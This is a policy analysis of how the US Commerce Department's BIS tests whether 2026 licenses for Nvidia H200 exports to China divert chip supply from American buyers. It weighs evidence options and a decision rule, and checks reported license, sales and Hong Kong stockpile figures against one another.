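Under the January rule, the applicant certifies that the export will not divert foundry capacity from American end users. Nvidia cannot always know this. Suppose it drops the Hangzhou retailer's order for 1,000 new H200s, which frees about 17 wafers at TSMC. If Nvidia keeps the production slots, it can say what it would make instead and show the orders. If it gives them up, TSMC decides who gets them. TSMC might choose Apple, Broadcom (which orders Google's chips) or a Taiwanese phone-chip company, or it might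 convert the line to a newer process sooner. That decision depends on contracts and schedules that Nvidia cannot see, and some of the other customers are its competitors.

TSMC also can't fully establish whether the 17 wafers would have served Americans. It knows that Broadcom ordered wafers for Google, but Google decides whether the finished chips go to Ohio or Finland. To establish this, BIS would need information from Nvidia, TSMC and Google.

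IFP suggests asking TSMC whether other American customers would want the freed inputs. In a shortage the answer is almost always yes, since designers with unfilled orders want more of every input. It would be more useful to ask which customer would have received the production slots, and when.

IFP would ask TSMC how fully its lines are running now, and the memory makers whether they have committed their output for the next 12 months. If the export chips already exist, BIS needs the same figures for the month when the suppliers committed the inputs. Otherwise the evidence would not include a shortage that ended during the review.

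BIS would not have to ask all of these questions for every application. A memory shortage affects every H200 application in the same quarter, so one set of answers from TSMC and the three HBM makers could serve them all. Each review could then focus on what that applicant's inputs would otherwise have been used to make.

### What to do when evidence is missing

The January rule lets BIS check claims with suppliers but does not require suppliers to answer, so BIS will often have to decide with incomplete evidence. IFP suggests that when an applicant cannot provide the information, BIS should consider whether the uncertainty counts against approval.

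BIS could refuse any application with a serious gap in its evidence. This would give Nvidia a reason to get the evidence from its suppliers, and Nvidia has some influence over them because it has reserved more than half of TSMC's expected CoWoS output for 2026. But a supplier that did not want to reveal its customers' orders could then block a harmless sale by staying silent, and a rival designer could exaggerate its own delays.

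BIS could instead approve the sale with conditions, such as monthly shipments that stop if American lead times lengthen. An exporter might then ship as much as possible before lead times lengthened. The conditions would also have to treat affiliated buyers as one buyer, or a company that had reached its limit could order through a subsidiary.

The third option is to accept a certification and audit it later. This is closest to the January rule, which allows BIS to approve a license on the promise of a certification before export. It is quick and works fairly well for facts in invoices, but it works badly for claims about factory capacity, which are hard to disprove afterwards. An exporter also has little reason to keep records of the choices it gave up.

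A certification could be weakened further if a distributor applies, because the delay test covers only the applicant's own products. A server company applying to export H200s could certify that its own American customers would not wait, even if it knew nothing about Nvidia's American customers. BIS could close this gap by requiring the chip's designer to certify as well.

When an agency is unsure whether a sale would divert supply, its decision depends on how much would be lost by wrongly approving or wrongly refusing it. Let *p* be the probability that the sale would divert supply, *L* the net harm if it did, and *G* the benefit lost by refusing a harmless sale. Approving has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *G*. Refusing is better when *p* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If the harm from diversion would be twice the benefit of a harmless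 sale, BIS should refuse whenever it thinks diversion is more than one-third likely.

For H200s made during the 2026 shortage, the probability of diversion was probably well above that level. This was much less clear for older stock in March 2026, and license conditions could remove most of the risk. A sensible agency would therefore refuse to license new production when the capacity evidence is missing, and approve old stock in batches after a matching offer to American buyers.

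Refusing a license works best before the exporter orders wafers, because making chips for a market that later closes can be costly. After the US government began requiring an export license for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. It sold only about $60 million of H20s under licenses granted that August.

Exporters can also avoid these questions by selling products that need no license. CNA cites a Reuters report that three large Chinese internet companies had ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, weaker graphics cards that comply with the export rules. Their combined list price was more than $35 billion, over ten times the value of Nvidia's reported H200 and other Hopper sales to China in 2026. If the cards use scarce wafers or memory, they could delay American orders far more than the H200s do,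 and the agency would not detect this through license review.

### What BIS licensed in 2026

Nvidia received a license in February 2026 to ship small amounts of H200s to specific Chinese customers. But on February 24, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House committee that he understood the department had approved no such shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports the same hearing. BIS may have issued the license in the last days of the month, or Peters, who does not run licensing, may not have known about it.

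By mid-May the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, but no chips had shipped, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that each company could buy up to 75,000 chips and that Lenovo and Foxconn could act as distributors. Blockport's details call for some caution because it dates the licenses to December 2025, which conflicts with Peters' testimony.

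Blockport also reports that the American licenses required buyers to use the chips only within China, while Chinese regulators told companies to use them only in their overseas operations. A buyer could not use the chips anywhere without violating one of these restrictions.

Nvidia shipped some H200s to China over the summer. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) quotes him as saying that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

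Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended October 25. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Kress announced the halt in shipments on November 17, one day after the Trump administration announced new controls on chip exports and remote access. Kress did not explain the decision, and the timing alone does not show that the new controls caused it.

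### Whether the figures fit together

The reported numbers of chips and the reported sales are hard to reconcile at the $27,000 price Chinese buyers were reportedly offered.

| Reported figure | Chips | Value at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips licensed, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 | $23.7 billion |
| Ten buyers at the reported limit of 75,000 | 750,000 | $20.3 billion |
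| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | $16.2 billion |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, quarter to July 26 | Fewer than 33,000 | Less than $0.89 billion |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, quarter to October 25 | About 89,000, if all were H200s | $2.4 billion |

The licensing figures are roughly consistent. Approvals for AMD chips, or for more buyers than the ten reported, could explain the difference between 750,000 and 879,000.

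The sales figures are also consistent with the testimony. Nothing had shipped by mid-May, Kessler described exports as minimal in July, and Nvidia reported small sales for the quarter ending that month.

The Hong Kong figure does not fit. At $27,000 per chip, Nvidia's sales in the two quarters would account for at most about 122,000 chips, leaving at least 478,000 of the 600,000 unexplained. Even at $17,000, the lowest price that industry sources gave IFP, the same revenue would account for only about 194,000. The average price would have to be below $5,500 to account for all 600,000.

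The most likely explanation is that Nvidia had not yet sold most of the chips. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so chips that Nvidia had moved to Hong Kong but still owned would not add to its revenue. Sales through a distributor could explain some of the gap, because Nvidia might not count a sale to Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, as a sale to China. The estimate could also be wrong, since it comes from two anonymous sources. If it is right, and Kessler was right in July, most of the chips reached Hong Kong in about four months.

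BIS can settle this more easily than outsiders can. H200s for China must ship from the United States, and exporters must declare licensed shipments to the US government. BIS could therefore compare the 600,000 with those declarations and ask Nvidia who owns the chips.

IFP estimated that AMD could export about 29,600 of its equivalent chips under the volume cap. If BIS licensed no more than that for AMD, at least 849,000 of the 879,000 licensed chips were Nvidia's. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock before it began making more for China, so filling its licenses would require about 149,000 newer chips, or more if it had sold some of the old ones elsewhere. IFP found strong evidence of displacement for these newer chips. BIS may have disagreed with that analysis, or it may have approved the licenses on the promise of a later certification.

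### Whether unused chips count as diverted

Leaving a chip unused does not undo any displacement caused by making it. An H200 made in February 2026 used the same amount of scarce memory whether it later trained a model in Hangzhou or sat in a box in Hong Kong.

Chips from old stock count as diverted only if an American buyer was willing to buy them when they left. If most of the 600,000 arrived after mid-July, they left after H200 rental prices had risen in the United States, which makes depletion more plausible.

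Americans might still be able to get some of the chips in Hong Kong. If Nvidia still owns them, it could bring some back and sell the university its 100. If Chinese companies own them, the university would have to buy from those companies, and the chips could need new authorization before going anywhere else. Who owns the chips also affects the risk of end-user diversion. CNA reports that small quantities of chips had already reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes, but its sources did not say how many or whether they came from the Hong Kong stockpile.

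BIS could have prevented much of this stranding by allowing exports only after the buyer showed that Beijing had approved the import. This condition is easy to check and would have kept the unsold H200s available to American customers. BIS would still have needed to review factory capacity before production began.

### BIS's record on the supply tests

As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have published a method for assessing supply diversion, a finding that a proposed export would cause it, or a denial on those grounds. It may still have refused an application for that reason without disclosing it, since license files are generally confidential. Such a refusal could be on the confidential list of applications that Congress received before Kessler's July testimony.

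The officials' reported testimony covered how many chips BIS had approved and how many had shipped, but not how BIS tested their effect on Americans. A House committee released records in November that list approvals, but the reported entries give no reasoning about supply. After that release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on Nvidia's exports to China were needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

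The Information reported that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals, which is another reason to want the reasoning in writing. A reviewer can check Nvidia's order book in a few weeks, but getting answers from TSMC and three memory makers takes longer, so rushing would weaken the capacity test most.

Some members of Congress took up the supply provisions early, and IFP cites statements about them from Senator Warren, Representative Moolenaar and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. By the July hearing, Huizenga was criticizing BIS's guidance on Blackwell chips. If the supply certification in the pending defense bill survives, Commerce would have to give Congress its own judgment about American supply. The January rule leaves that judgment to the exporter.
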